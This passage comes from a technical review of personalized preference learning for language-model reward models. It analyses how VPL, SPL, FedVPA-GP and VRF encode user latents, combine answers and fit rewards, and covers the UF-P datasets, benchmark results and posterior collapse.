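Kalra and colleagues' own method, P3L, accepts any number of answers by replacing the encoder with a formula. The formula weights each candidate preference direction by the exponential of the average log-likelihood of the user's answers under that direction. Because it averages the log-likelihoods, where Bayes' rule would sum them, the weights also don't reflect how many answers the user gave. If the candidates were the dog and cat types, P3L would give the dog type the same weight, 0.9, after one answer for dogs as after a hundred.

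### When every answer is reversed

Two users who give opposite answers to every question should generally get different latents. Kim and Kim tested this on Pets by swapping the chosen and rejected responses throughout each user's context and running the encoder again. In a VPL model built on Llama-3.2-3B, the swap changed the sign of the mean and left the variance almost the same. The encoder learned this during training, as the original and swapped contexts gave similar means early on and the means later moved apart. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, swapping changed neither the mean nor the variance, which is a sign of posterior collapse.

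The encoder's mirrored response to reversed answers is right for Pets because the contexts contain only dog-cat pairs. Reversing a dog person's answers produces exactly a cat person's answers, and the two sets of answers are equally strong evidence. Kim and Kim later made mirroring a training target in SPL.

A mirrored encoder is not right for every population. Suppose half the users prefer dogs with a reward gap of 2.2 and the other half are indifferent. An answer for dogs raises the probability that a user prefers dogs from 0.5 to $0.9/(0.9+0.5) = 0.64$. An answer for cats lowers it to $0.1/(0.1+0.5) = 0.17$, whereas a mirrored encoder would give 0.36. The answer for cats is stronger evidence than the answer for dogs, so it should move the distribution further and leave it narrower.

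Poddar and colleagues checked a less extreme case by reversing a random share of the context labels after training. With half the labels reversed, the answers contain no information about the user, so VPL's accuracy fell to that of the ordinary BTL model.

### Two embeddings or their difference

The pair encoder has to learn that swapping its two inputs reverses the preference. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, build part of this into the input. Their method, FedVPA-GP, adapts VPL to federated learning, where each user's data stay on a local device and a server combines the model updates. For each comparison, the encoder receives only the difference

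$$\Delta h = h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}},$$

where $h$ is the frozen model's state at the last token of the response. Swapping the responses turns $\Delta h$ into $-\Delta h$. If everything after this were linear with no constant terms, the mean would change sign exactly. FedVPA-GP passes the difference through a nonlinear network, so its encoder can still depart from this symmetry.

Koo and colleagues subtract one embedding from the other because much of an embedding describes what a response is about, while the latent should capture what made one response better than the other. Subtraction cancels much of what the two embeddings share. It also halves the input. For embeddings of 4,096 numbers and a first layer of 1,024 units, this reduces the layer's weights from 8.4 million to 4.2 million, which helps when data are scarce.

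Whether subtraction loses anything depends on the reward. If a user's reward is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, then

$$r(w) - r(l) = u \cdot h_w - u \cdot h_l = u \cdot (h_w - h_l),$$

where $u$ holds that user's weights, and the BTL probability depends only on the difference. P3L assumes a reward of this kind and also works with differences.

With a nonlinear reward, what the two response embeddings share, such as the topic, can matter. A user may want short answers to programming questions and long ones to medical questions. A preference for the shorter response then reveals something different about the user in each case, and subtracting the embeddings may remove the information needed to tell the cases apart. A pair encoder that receives both embeddings can learn to subtract them by giving them opposite weights, but it can also keep information about the topic.

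No experiment has yet settled which input is better. In their ablations, Koo and colleagues vary the prior and an added loss term but always use the difference embedding.

FedVPA-GP also combines a user's answers differently from VPL. It produces a mean for each comparison and averages these means to describe the user, so it too accepts any number of answers in any order. It uses the spread of the sampled latents as the user's variance. That spread measures how much the comparisons differ from one another and, unlike a proper posterior variance, does not shrink toward zero as the user answers more comparisons.

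Its training procedure also has the shortcut described earlier for VPL's Algorithm 1.

### Several contexts for each target

VPL's language version avoids that shortcut by keeping the target out of the context, but another shortcut remains. In UF-P-2, Poddar and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the two users disagree. Every target therefore appears twice in the data, once for each user with opposite labels, and only the context distinguishes the two copies.

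If each copy always came with the same context, the model could memorize which context goes with which label. For example, suppose the helpfulness user's context includes a question about volcanoes and the honesty user's does not. The model could then fit both training labels for this target by predicting response A whenever the context mentions volcanoes, but that rule has nothing to do with helpfulness and would fail for a new user.

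Repeating each target with four or eight different contexts, as Poddar and colleagues do, makes such coincidences rare. Suppose both users draw eight questions at a time from the same pool of 16. If the target is paired with one context from each user, a given question has a one-in-four chance of appearing in the first user's context but not the second's. With eight contexts from each user, the chance that it appears in all eight of the first user's and none of the second's is one in 65,536. All eight of a user's contexts reflect the same preference, so the encoder has to extract that preference to predict the label every time.

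Poddar and colleagues consider the repeats essential but give no accuracy figures for training without them. Drawing a new context each time a target comes up would serve the same purpose and would show the model more contexts over many passes through the data.

Neither approach stops the encoder from memorizing the pool. Two random contexts of eight questions share four on average when the pool has 16 questions (the Llama experiments) and fewer than one when it has 100 (the GPT-2 experiments). Because the two UF-P-2 users disagree on every question, the encoder could learn a lookup table of 16 answers without learning what makes a response helpful.

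Such a table would work for new users who answer the same questions. Poddar and colleagues have this use in mind, with each user answering two to eight questions from a fixed survey. They leave preferences expressed in ordinary conversation to future work, and the table would not help with those. The VPL reimplementation in *SynthesizeMe!* comes closer to that setting because it draws 5, 10 or 15 context comparisons from the user's own earlier conversations.

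### One draw, the mean or an average

The encoder outputs a distribution over $z$, but the reward model takes a specific value as input. During training, VPL draws one at random from the distribution. At evaluation, the *SynthesizeMe!* reimplementation sets the variance to zero, so it always uses the mean. A third option is to draw many values and average the predicted probabilities.

The earlier one-coordinate example shows the difference, where positive values of $z$ stand for dog people and negative values for cat people. After one answer for dogs, the best Gaussian has a positive mean and 86% of its probability above zero. The table gives the prediction from this Gaussian for the next dog-cat choice.

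| Value of $z$ | Predicted probability of dogs | Expected log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.70 |
| The mean | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Average over many draws | 0.79 | 0.475 |
| Exact Bayesian answer | 0.82 | 0.471 |

Predicting from one random draw of the latent gives a slightly higher loss than always predicting 0.5, which has a loss of 0.69. The draw lands on the wrong side of zero 14% of the time, so the model would sometimes reverse its prediction for the same user and pair. Using the mean fixes this, but it gives a prediction of 0.9, which is appropriate for a user who is certainly a dog person. That ignores the chance that the user is a cat person who answered by mistake.

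That loss doesn't show up in the pairwise accuracy that *SynthesizeMe!* reports when both methods favor the same response. But the methods can also favor different responses. Suppose the encoder gives a 60% chance that the user slightly prefers A and would choose it 55% of the time, and a 40% chance that the user strongly prefers B and would choose A only 10% of the time. If the mean falls in the region of latent space where users slightly prefer A, the model predicts A. The average probability of choosing A is $0.6 \times 0.55 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.37$, so B is the better prediction.

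The mean is least reliable for users who have revealed little about their preferences. For someone who has compared only birds with rabbits, the mean should be near zero, which in this example is the boundary between dog people and cat people. A tiny shift in the mean would then move the prediction from 0.1 to 0.9, whereas averaging predictions over draws of the latent would give about 0.5.

Averaging over draws of $z$ takes little extra compute in VPL's language version, because $z$ enters only after the language model has embedded the target responses. Each extra draw requires rerunning only the small network that computes the reward. Averaging helps only if the variance is meaningful, and training with a KL weight of zero does not produce such a variance. Using the mean of $z$ then gives nearly the same prediction as averaging.

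## How the reward model uses the latent

The reward model combines the user's latent $z$, produced by the encoder, with the response. The BTL probability that the user prefers response $A$ to response $B$ depends only on $r(A, z) - r(B, z)$, so any part of the reward that depends on $z$ alone cancels out. The latent can therefore personalize a prediction only by changing how much the features of a response count toward its reward.

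### Concatenation

VPL's reward model joins the two vectors end to end and passes the result through a small network:

$$r(y, z) = \mathrm{MLP}\big([e(y);\, z]\big),$$

where $e(y)$ is the language model's embedding of the prompt and response $y$. The network's first layer computes $g(W_e\, e(y) + W_z\, z + b)$, where $g$ is a nonlinear function. For any one user $W_z z$ is a constant, so the latent shifts the thresholds at which the hidden units switch on.

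The nonlinearity is essential. A purely linear network would compute $u \cdot e(y) + v \cdot z$, and the second term would cancel, leaving the same prediction for everyone. With it, two hidden units are enough for Pets. Let $e$ be 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, let $z$ be 1 for dog people and −1 for cat people, and write $[t]_+$ for the larger of $t$ and 0. Then

$$r(e, z) = 1.1\big([e + z]_+ - [e - z]_+\big)$$

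puts dogs 2.2 above cats for a dog person and 2.2 below for a cat person. At $z = 0$ the two animals get equal rewards.

With enough hidden units, this design can approximate any smooth dependence on the response and the latent. But the model has to learn the interaction between them during training, and setting $W_z$ to zero always gives a working BTL model. Poddar and colleagues adapted the language model along with the small network, and needed at least one full pass through the data to fit the encoder and the reward model, unlike in typical RLHF.

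### Scaling and shifting the embedding

The decoder in SPL has the interaction built in. Small networks turn $z$ into a scale $s(z)$ and a shift $t(z)$, each with one number per coordinate of the embedding, and the decoder computes the reward from

$$\tilde e = s(z) \odot e(y) + t(z),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. If the last step is a weighted sum with weights $w$, the reward is

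$$r(y, z) = \sum_j w_j\, s_j(z)\, e_j(y) + w \cdot t(z).$$

The shift cancels when two responses are compared, but the scale gives each user their own weight, $w_j s_j(z)$, on every coordinate. For Pets, $s(z) = z$ on the dog-cat coordinate would be enough. If the last step is nonlinear, the shift can also matter, as $W_z z$ does in VPL.

Kim and Kim report that this decoder raises accuracy earlier in training. They also argue that it amplifies the latent's effect when the preference signal is clear and reduces it when the signal is uncertain. However, the decoder receives only one sampled value of $z$, without the variance. A sample from a wide distribution can be as far from zero as a sample for a user with strong preferences, so the decoder cannot reliably distinguish the two.

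### Adding to the choice scores

FedVPA-GP, the federated variant of VPL, has no separate reward for each response. A language model reads a conversation followed by two responses labeled A and B, and produces a score (a logit) for each letter as its answer. Koo and colleagues add a function of the latent to the two scores:

$$\mathrm{logits}(A, B \mid z) = \mathrm{logits}_{\text{base}}(A, B) + f(z).$$

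The probability of choosing A is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid z) = \sigma\big(b(A, B) + c(z)\big),$$

where $b$ is the difference between the base scores and $c(z)$ is the difference between the two outputs of $f$. The responses do not enter $c(z)$. A positive value makes the user more likely to choose whichever response has the letter A.

This cannot represent a preference for dogs. Suppose the base scores are equal and $c = 2.2$. The model predicts that the user picks the dog response 90% of the time when it has the letter A and 10% of the time when it has the letter B. More generally, let $d$ be the base model's gap in favor of the response the user likes. If the order of responses is random, the average loss is

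$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\sigma(d + c) - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\sigma(d - c),$$

which is smallest at $c = 0$ for every $d$. The best adjustment for every user is therefore no adjustment. The formula can express a habit of picking the first response, but not a taste.

The latent $z$ can still lower the training loss, because Koo and colleagues' algorithm encodes the chosen-minus-rejected difference of the same pair whose label it then predicts. The language model reads response B after response A, so their embeddings probably differ systematically. The sign of the chosen-minus-rejected difference would then reveal whether A or B was chosen, and $f$ could copy that letter. For one of their two base models, Qwen-2 0.5B, they also drop the base scores at random half of the time to make the prediction depend on the latent. Without the base scores, the loss can fall below that of a coin flip only if $z$ reveals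 the letter.

In tests with 10 clients on Qwen-2 0.5B, a GPT-4-class judge preferred FedVPA-GP's responses to the unmodified model's 66% of the time for helpfulness and 89% for harmlessness. A federated method with one selector for everyone scored 49% and 75%. Under the published equations, personalizing the selector does not explain this gain, so either the code differs from the equations or the gain has another source. Adding a response-dependent term such as $g(z) \cdot (h_A - h_B)$, where $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the two responses' embeddings, would fix the problem because the term changes sign when the responses are swapped.

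### A weighted sum of shared rewards

The fourth design learns $K$ reward functions that all users share, called basis rewards, and gives each user a set of weights:

$$r_u(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, \phi_k(y).$$

One basis reward might favor concise answers and another formal ones. If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, a user's reward gap on any pair lies between the smallest and largest gaps among the basis rewards. These weights can't reverse a basis reward, so dog people and cat people each need their own. If a dog reward with a gap of 2.2 has a weight of 0.9 and a cat reward with a gap of −2.2 has a weight of 0.1, the user's gap is 1.76 and the predicted probability of choosing dogs is 0.85.

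LoRe and PReF, two earlier methods of this kind, fit the weights to each new user's answers by optimization. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) introduces Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), which gets the weights from a variational encoder instead. VRF combines VPL's amortized inference with basis rewards.

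VRF starts with one vector per context comparison:

$$v_i = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}(h_i^+ + h_i^-)\,;\; h_i^+ - h_i^-\right],$$

where $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses. The difference shows the direction of the preference, and the average keeps the shared content that FedVPA-GP's subtraction removes. A two-layer network turns each $v_i$ into a Gaussian with 64 coordinates. VRF then multiplies these Gaussians together, which for each coordinate gives

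$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i / \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1 / \sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1 / \sigma_i^2}.$$

Comparisons with a smaller variance have more weight. If one comparison gives a mean of 1 with variance 0.25 and another gives a mean of 0 with variance 1, their product has mean 0.8 and variance 0.2. An uninformative comparison, such as birds against rabbits, can get a large variance and barely affect the product. Unlike an average, the product also reflects the number of answers, so eight comparisons with equal variances give one-eighth the variance of a single one.

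However, the formula for $\sigma_u^2$ does not contain the means, so contradictory answers narrow the distribution as much as consistent ones do. In the two-type example, after one answer for dogs and one for cats, Bayes' rule gives complete uncertainty about the type again. The product of Gaussians instead implies that the user is probably between the two types.

### From a distribution to weights

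Each basis reward in VRF has a matching Gaussian, $p_k$, in the same space as the users, with a mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ that training adjusts. VRF compares a user's distribution $q_u$ with each of these by the squared Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Averaged over the $D = 64$ coordinates, it is

$$\mathcal{W}^2(q_u, p_k) = \frac{1}{D}\left(\|\mu_u - \mu_k\|^2 + \|\sigma_u - \sigma_k\|^2\right).$$

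A softmax turns the distances into weights that sum to one, with the nearest basis getting the largest:

$$w_{u,k} = \frac{\exp(-\mathcal{W}^2(q_u, p_k)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(-\mathcal{W}^2(q_u, p_j)/\tau)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the weights are spread. VRF computes the weights directly from the mean and standard deviation, so it predicts a reward without drawing a random $z$.

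The formula does not guarantee that a more uncertain user gets more even weights. If all bases have the same spread, the term $\|\sigma_u - \sigma_k\|^2$ is the same for each of them and cancels in the softmax. For example, with one coordinate, a temperature of 1, a dog basis at 1 and a cat basis at −1, a user with mean 0.5 gets a weight of 0.88 on the dog basis whether their standard deviation is 0.2 or 2.

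Uncertainty about the user affects the weights when the bases differ in spread. If the dog and cat bases each have a standard deviation of 0.3 and a third basis at 0 has a standard deviation of 1, the weight on the third basis rises from 0.32 to 0.59 as the user's standard deviation rises from 0.2 to 1. If training gives this wide basis a reward that suits most people, users whose type is uncertain will get a sensible default, but no term in the objective requires this.

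Uncertainty enters a second time in the loss. For a target pair, let $\Delta\phi_k$ be the gap that basis $k$ assigns to it. VRF computes the weighted mean $m$ and variance $v$ of these gaps, then predicts

$$P(A \succ B) \approx \sigma\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v / 8}}\right), \qquad m = \sum_k w_{u,k}\,\Delta\phi_k, \quad v = \sum_k w_{u,k}\,(\Delta\phi_k - m)^2.$$

This is a standard approximation to the average of the logistic function over a Gaussian. When the bases that matter to a user disagree about a pair, $v$ is large, the prediction moves toward 0.5, and the pair has less influence on training. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on the dog and cat rewards, $m = 1.76$ and $v = 1.74$, and accounting for $v$ lowers the prediction from 0.85 to 0.80. If the user has a 90% chance of being a dog person, the exact Bayesian prediction is 0.82.

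The correction leaves the sign of $m$ unchanged, so it never changes which response the model favors. Any gain in accuracy must come from its effect on training. The correction also treats a user who likes both styles equally the same as a user of unknown type, because both have even weights.

The last two terms of the objective are a penalty on bases that lie too close together and a KL term with a weight of 0.001. The KL term's prior is an equal mixture of the $K$ basis Gaussians. Unlike VPL's single Gaussian, this prior can have a separate peak for each type of user.

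### How VRF compares with its rivals

Lee and colleagues tested VRF on one dataset of simulated users and two of real people. They built reward models on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, and averaged results over five runs. They compared VRF with BTL, VPL, LoRe, PReF and PAL, which represents each user as an ideal point in a shared space.

The simulated users come from PersonalLLM, in which ten reward models scored eight responses to each of 9,402 prompts. Each user has random weights on those ten scores, and each comparison pairs the response that scores highest under those weights with the one that scores lowest. The table gives accuracy in percent. New users supplied nine context comparisons on average.

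| Method | Training users, most diverse | New users, most diverse | New users, least diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTL | 90.3 | 90.5 | 94.6 |
| VPL | 86.4 | 86.9 | 91.5 |
| PAL | 88.8 | 89.3 | 92.8 |
| LoRe | 89.4 | 88.6 | 92.5 |
| PReF | 94.4 | 81.1 | 90.4 |
| VRF | 95.6 | 95.1 | 96.4 |

BTL does well without any information about the user, probably because the best and worst of eight responses are easy to tell apart on most scales. For new users, VRF is the only personalized method that beats BTL. PReF nearly matches VRF on users from the training data but drops 13 points on new ones.

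The differences are smaller with real people. Lee and colleagues trained on 623 people from PRISM, a dataset of chatbot response ratings, and tested on 623 new users. VRF predicted 61.6% of the new users' choices, compared with 60.8% for PAL, 60.2% for BTL, 59.7% for LoRe and 58.8% for VPL. On TL;DR, a dataset of choices between summaries of Reddit posts, VRF scored 62.4% for new annotators, compared with 61.0% for LoRe, 60.6% for PAL, 60.4% for BTL and 56.7% for VPL. The TL;DR models were trained on 150 labels from each of 20 annotators, which is a small number of people for learning how preferences vary.

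In Lee and colleagues' tests, VPL scored below BTL on every dataset. VPL could have matched BTL by ignoring the latent, so its lower scores must come from training, for example from fitting the contexts of known users too closely. Lee and colleagues were comparing VPL with their own method, but they report tuning each baseline by its original protocol.

Part of VRF's advantage may also have little to do with personalization. Its lead over PAL on PRISM was largest, at 1.9 points, when each new user supplied only one comparison, which gives little information about a person. The training losses also have a large effect. Replacing the variance-corrected loss with the ordinary BTL loss lowered accuracy for new PRISM users to 58.1%, and removing the penalty on nearby bases lowered it to 58.2%, both below plain BTL. Giving VRF another randomly chosen user's context comparisons would show how much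 of its accuracy depends on knowing the user.

VRF's probabilities are also better than BTL's in most settings. On PRISM, VRF's log-loss was 0.635 and BTL's was 0.686, while always predicting 0.5 would give 0.693. On TL;DR with 150 labels per annotator, VRF's log-loss was 0.720 and BTL's was 0.728. Both are worse than always predicting 0.5, even though the models were right about 60% of the time, because they were too confident when they were wrong.

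Once the language model has embedded the context, VRF takes 0.6 milliseconds to compute a new user's weights, and VPL takes 0.2 milliseconds to infer its latent. PAL, LoRe and PReF take 83 to 114 milliseconds because they run an optimization for each user. VRF also chose the best responses from sets of eight, as judged by GPT-5.1, which had each user's profile. The test may favor VRF because the eight candidates followed style labels that Lee and colleagues derived from VRF's own bases.

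### Building UF-P-2 and UF-P-4

The original evidence for VPL on language comes from UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, in which each simulated user judges UltraFeedback responses by a single attribute. Poddar and colleagues describe UltraFeedback as 64,000 pairs of responses.

UF-P-2 excludes every pair on which the two users agreed or either was undecided. About 4,000 pairs remain, or 6% of the original, so the dataset contains far more conflict than UltraFeedback as a whole.

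To build UF-P-4, Poddar and colleagues first removed the pairs on which all four users agreed, then removed from each user's data the pairs that user scored equally. This left about 7,500 pairs per user.

Both datasets draw their contexts from the fixed survey pools described earlier, which have 100 questions for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama. The number 100 is part of the datasets' names in *vpl llm*, the code for the language experiments.

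### VPL's results in 2024

The table shows the accuracies that Poddar and colleagues reported, in percent. DPL stands for distributional preference learning.

| Dataset and language model | BTL | DPL | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2, GPT-2 | 49.84 | 49.57 | 74.75 |
| UF-P-2, Llama-2-7B | 47.17 | 49.51 | 76.41 |
| UF-P-4, GPT-2 | 53.48 | 52.92 | 61.49 |

The baselines' scores on UF-P-2 result from the filtering, which leaves only pairs on which the two users disagree. Any single ranking of a pair is right for exactly one of them, so even a perfect judge of response quality would score 50%. VPL's lead of 25 points or more shows that it uses the latent, but doesn't measure how much VPL would help a population that agrees on most questions.

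Inferring the type is also unusually easy. As in Pets, one context answer is enough to identify it, so the other seven are redundant. The encoder could therefore succeed using only the lookup table of survey answers described earlier.

Poddar and colleagues also trained both models on only the honesty user's labels from UF-P-4, which gives an idea of the accuracy to expect when the type is known. BTL scored 77.04% and VPL 77.16%, so adding a latent did not reduce accuracy when there was only one type. Lee and colleagues later showed that this does not hold in every setting.

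The same experiment suggests that VPL identified the type almost perfectly on UF-P-2. Suppose a model that knows the type is right 77% of the time. A model that infers the wrong type reverses its ranking and is right only 23% of the time. If the model infers the correct type with probability $p$, its accuracy is

$$0.77\,p + 0.23\,(1 - p).$$

An accuracy of 74.75% corresponds to $p = 0.96$, and 76.41% to $p = 0.99$. These estimates are rough because the 77% comes from a different set of pairs. Still, most of VPL's errors on UF-P-2 probably came from misjudging a response's helpfulness or honesty rather than from inferring the wrong user type.

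UF-P-4 is a better test of inference because a context answer may fit several types. BTL can score above 50% by predicting the majority's choice when three of the four users agree. VPL's lead shrank to 8 points, and its accuracy was about 16 points lower than in the honesty experiment. Some of this shortfall may reflect GPT-2's limited ability to judge responses, since the honesty experiment may have used a different language model. Poddar and colleagues do not state which one they used.

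### Two datasets with the same name

Kim and Kim also report results on a dataset called UF-P-2, but their BTL baselines scored 62.25% and 62.59%. No BTL model could score that high on balanced data in which the two users disagree about every pair, regardless of which language model it uses.

This is probably because Kim and Kim kept pairs on which the users agree. They say they chose the winning and losing response to each prompt by the relevant attribute, and they mention no filtering step. Their dataset sizes support this. UF-P-2 has 55,636 training samples and UF-P-4 has 111,272, or 27,818 per type in both. Removing pairs on which users agree would normally leave a different number per type with two types than with four, as it did for Poddar and colleagues.

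A single reward can be right for both users on a pair where they agree. If it were right on 77% of such pairs and 50% of the others, an overall accuracy of 62% would mean the users agree on about 45% of pairs. The true share could be quite different, because it also depends on how Kim and Kim labeled responses with equal scores.

Scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable, and VPL's accuracy of about 62% in Kim and Kim's tests is not a failed replication of the earlier 75%. It is still a poor result, because it is no better than BTL's on the same data. Uninformative contexts are unlikely to be the reason. If the users agree on 45% of questions, the chance that they agree on all eight questions in a context is about one in 600.

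## Posterior collapse, in which the model ignores the latent

In posterior collapse, the encoder outputs the same distribution over $z$ for every user, and the reward model ignores $z$. The model still predicts choices, but it makes the same predictions for every user, as an ordinary BTL model does. This is common in variational autoencoders. Kim and Kim, who presented SPL at ICLR 2026, believe they were the first to identify it in preference learning. On their version of UF-P-4, VPL collapsed at every KL weight they tried.

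### What a latent costs

Using the latent increases the KL term, so it improves the training objective only if it also raises the labels' probability enough to compensate. Suppose the encoder gives a dog person a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 0.25 in one coordinate. Its KL divergence from a standard Gaussian prior is 0.818 nats, by the formula given earlier.

If this latent raises the probability of the user's dog-cat answer from 0.5 to 0.9, the log-likelihood rises by $\ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588$ nats. At a KL weight of 1, the gain from one such label per user is smaller than the KL penalty for using the latent, so the objective is higher if the model ignores $z$. Two such labels raise the log-likelihood by 1.176 nats, which exceeds the penalty.

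A better choice of Gaussian would not help when each user gives only one label. The ELBO cannot exceed the log-probability of the labels, and with equal numbers of dog and cat people, a single dog-cat label has probability 0.5 whether or not the model separates the types. Separating them can improve the objective only when a user gives at least two labels. If users give their type's answer 90% of the time, the average log-probability of two labels from one user is −1.16 for a model with types and −1.39 for a model without them, so the latent can improve the objective by at most 0.22 nats per user. Labels on which all users agree do not increase this gain, so a user may answer eight questions and still give only one or two useful labels.

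At the KL weights that Kim and Kim used, the penalty is far too small for this trade-off to matter. In their main comparison, the weight was $3 \times 10^{-6}$ for both VPL and SPL. Even if all 1,024 coordinates of $z$ had a divergence of 0.818 nats, the penalty would be

$$1{,}024 \times 0.818 \times 3 \times 10^{-6} \approx 0.0025 \text{ nats}.$$

To offset its penalty, the latent would only have to raise the probability of one label in 230 from 0.5 to 0.9. The penalty was even smaller early in training, because Kim and Kim multiplied the penalty's weight by a schedule that starts at 0 and has a cycle of 10,000 steps. With their batch size, training on UF-P-4 takes only about 3,500 steps.

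The penalty alone therefore cannot explain why VPL collapsed, but it may explain why the encoder's output approached the prior. Kim and Kim found that the encoder's means and log-variances carried some signal at first and then drifted toward zero, their value under the prior. Only the KL term pushes them toward that value in particular. Once the reward model stops using $z$, the labels no longer affect the encoder, so even a tiny penalty can move it. Kim and Kim's optimizer, AdamW, makes this easier because it scales up small gradients.

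### Why the reward model might stop using the latent

Kim and Kim suggest that the reward model can do well enough without $z$ because its input includes the full prompt and response. On their version of UF-P-2, a BTL model predicts 62% of choices correctly, so training can lower the loss by learning which responses users generally prefer. A shared reward doesn't help on Poddar and colleagues' version, which contains only pairs on which users disagree, and VPL beat BTL by a wide margin there. This fits the explanation, although the two experiments also used different language models and KL weights.

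However, the text cannot show which of two users with opposite preferences is choosing, so a model with a good shared reward could still lower its loss by using $z$. Something must also prevent it from learning to use $z$ later in training.

One candidate is noise in the latent early in training, which Kim and Kim also mention. Suppose the reward model scores dogs above cats by $az$, where $a$ measures how strongly the latent affects the reward. The encoder outputs a Gaussian with mean $m$ for dog people and $-m$ for cat people, with standard deviation $s$ in both cases. When $az$ is small, the average log-probability of the answer typical of the user's type is about

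$$-\ln 2 + \frac{am}{2} - \frac{a^2(m^2 + s^2)}{8}.$$

The best choice of $a$ improves on a coin flip by $m^2 / \big(2(m^2 + s^2)\big)$, which is at most 0.005 nats when the encoder has barely begun to separate the types ($m = 0.1$, $s = 1$). Neither network gets a useful training signal until the other has started to work, because any use of $z$ makes predictions worse when $m$ is zero, and changing $m$ has no effect on predictions when $a$ is zero.

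*Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) describes a similar problem in autoencoders. The true posterior changes whenever the decoder changes, and early in training the encoder lags behind, which encourages the model to ignore the latent. The paper proposes training the encoder much more before each decoder update while the latent carries little information. *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (2020) argues that this takes too much time. It also reports that the encoder's output matches the prior long before the true posterior does. This is the reverse of the order suggested above for VPL, but the paper attributes it to decoders that generate text word by word, which a reward model does not do.

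Collapse can occur even with exact inference. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, studied linear autoencoders, whose exact likelihood can be written as a formula. Switching off a latent dimension gives a point where the gradient of this likelihood is zero. If the model assumes too much noise in the data, that point becomes a local maximum, and gradient ascent cannot leave it. They proved that the ELBO adds no local maxima in the linear case.

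The assumed noise also mattered in Lucas and colleagues' nonlinear networks, which had 200 latent dimensions and learned to reconstruct handwritten digits. When the noise variance was fixed at 10, 90% of the dimensions collapsed, compared with 27% at 1 and none at 0.01. The starting value still had an effect when the model learned the variance. 74% of dimensions collapsed when the variance started at 10, and 48% when it started at 1. They also found that raising the KL weight gradually from 0 to 1 usually only postponed the collapse.

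A BTL model has no separate noise variance, but small reward gaps have a similar effect because they imply nearly random answers. The formula for dog and cat people also has a stationary point, at $a = 0$ and $m = 0$. Training can leave this point but progresses slowly near it.

Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, give an exact condition for collapse. They call a latent non-identifiable if the probability of the observed data is the same for every value of $z$. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by that probability, so the posterior equals the prior exactly when the latent is non-identifiable. In a preference model, this means no reward gap in the data depends on $z$. The condition applies to one dataset and one setting of the network's weights, so a model can move into and out of collapse during training.

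The paper's example is a model whose latent has two values and whose decoder is very flexible. The model can fit two-cluster data by assigning one cluster to each value, or by letting the decoder produce the whole dataset from either value. Both solutions fit equally well, but the latent has collapsed in the second. Preference data with one label per user has the same ambiguity, and having several labels per user removes it.

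Wang and colleagues propose decoders in which different values of $z$ always produce different predictions. VPL's decoder doesn't guarantee this, because its weights on $z$ can be zero. Wang and colleagues' theorem assumes exact inference, and they note that an overly restricted family of distributions can collapse even when the true posterior has not.

On UF-P-4, the collapse more likely came from a training problem. Each user supplies up to eight labels, and SPL later showed that a latent can improve predictions on the same data, so the collapsed solution was probably a poor local optimum.

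### Detecting collapse

Researchers check for collapse in several ways, and each can miss something.

| Check | Sign of collapse | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence in each coordinate | Close to zero for almost every context | Without a KL penalty, every user can get the same narrow distribution, far from the prior |
| Active units | No coordinate's mean varies across users | The means may vary with the topics of the questions instead of with preferences |
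| Replacing $z$ with noise from the prior | The labels' log-probability stays the same | Noise unlike any user's latent can worsen predictions even if $z$ reveals nothing about the user |
| Reversing every label in the context | The mean stays the same | A changed mean shows that the encoder responds to the answers, but the reward model may still ignore $z$ |

*Variational Meta Reinforcement Learning for Social Robotics* (2022) recommends the first check for PEARL, a method that infers a robot's task from experience much as VPL infers a user's preferences. Lucas and colleagues count a coordinate as collapsed if its divergence is below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of inputs.

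Kim and Kim count a coordinate of $z$ as active if the variance of its mean exceeds 0.005, so the measure depends on the scale of $z$. Means of +0.05 for dog people and −0.05 for cat people have a variance of 0.0025, so the coordinate would not count as active. The reward model could still separate the types perfectly if the encoder's standard deviation is small enough. Conversely, an encoder with random weights can have many active units, because different texts produce different outputs.

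When Kim and Kim replaced $z$ with noise, the log-probability of the labels barely changed under VPL at any point in training, while under SPL a difference persisted. A more direct test would substitute another user's latent, because this keeps $z$ within the range the reward model has seen and removes only the match between latent and user.

The label-reversal test on Pets, described earlier, indicated that VPL with Llama-3.1-8B had collapsed. But Kim and Kim also report 75.33% accuracy for VPL with this language model on Pets, compared with 60.74% for BTL. A fully collapsed model should not beat BTL by about 15 points, so the two results probably come from different training runs or settings.

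Kalra and colleagues use "posterior collapse" more loosely, to describe VPL encoders that returned invalid numbers in two control environments. That is a numerical failure, a separate problem from the model ignoring the latent.

### How SPL works

SPL trains the encoder to give opposite means for opposite answers, as a working VPL model did on Pets. Kim and Kim run the encoder on each context and on its reversed copy, then add a guidance loss:

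$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu')\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1 - \cos(\ell, \ell')\big).$$

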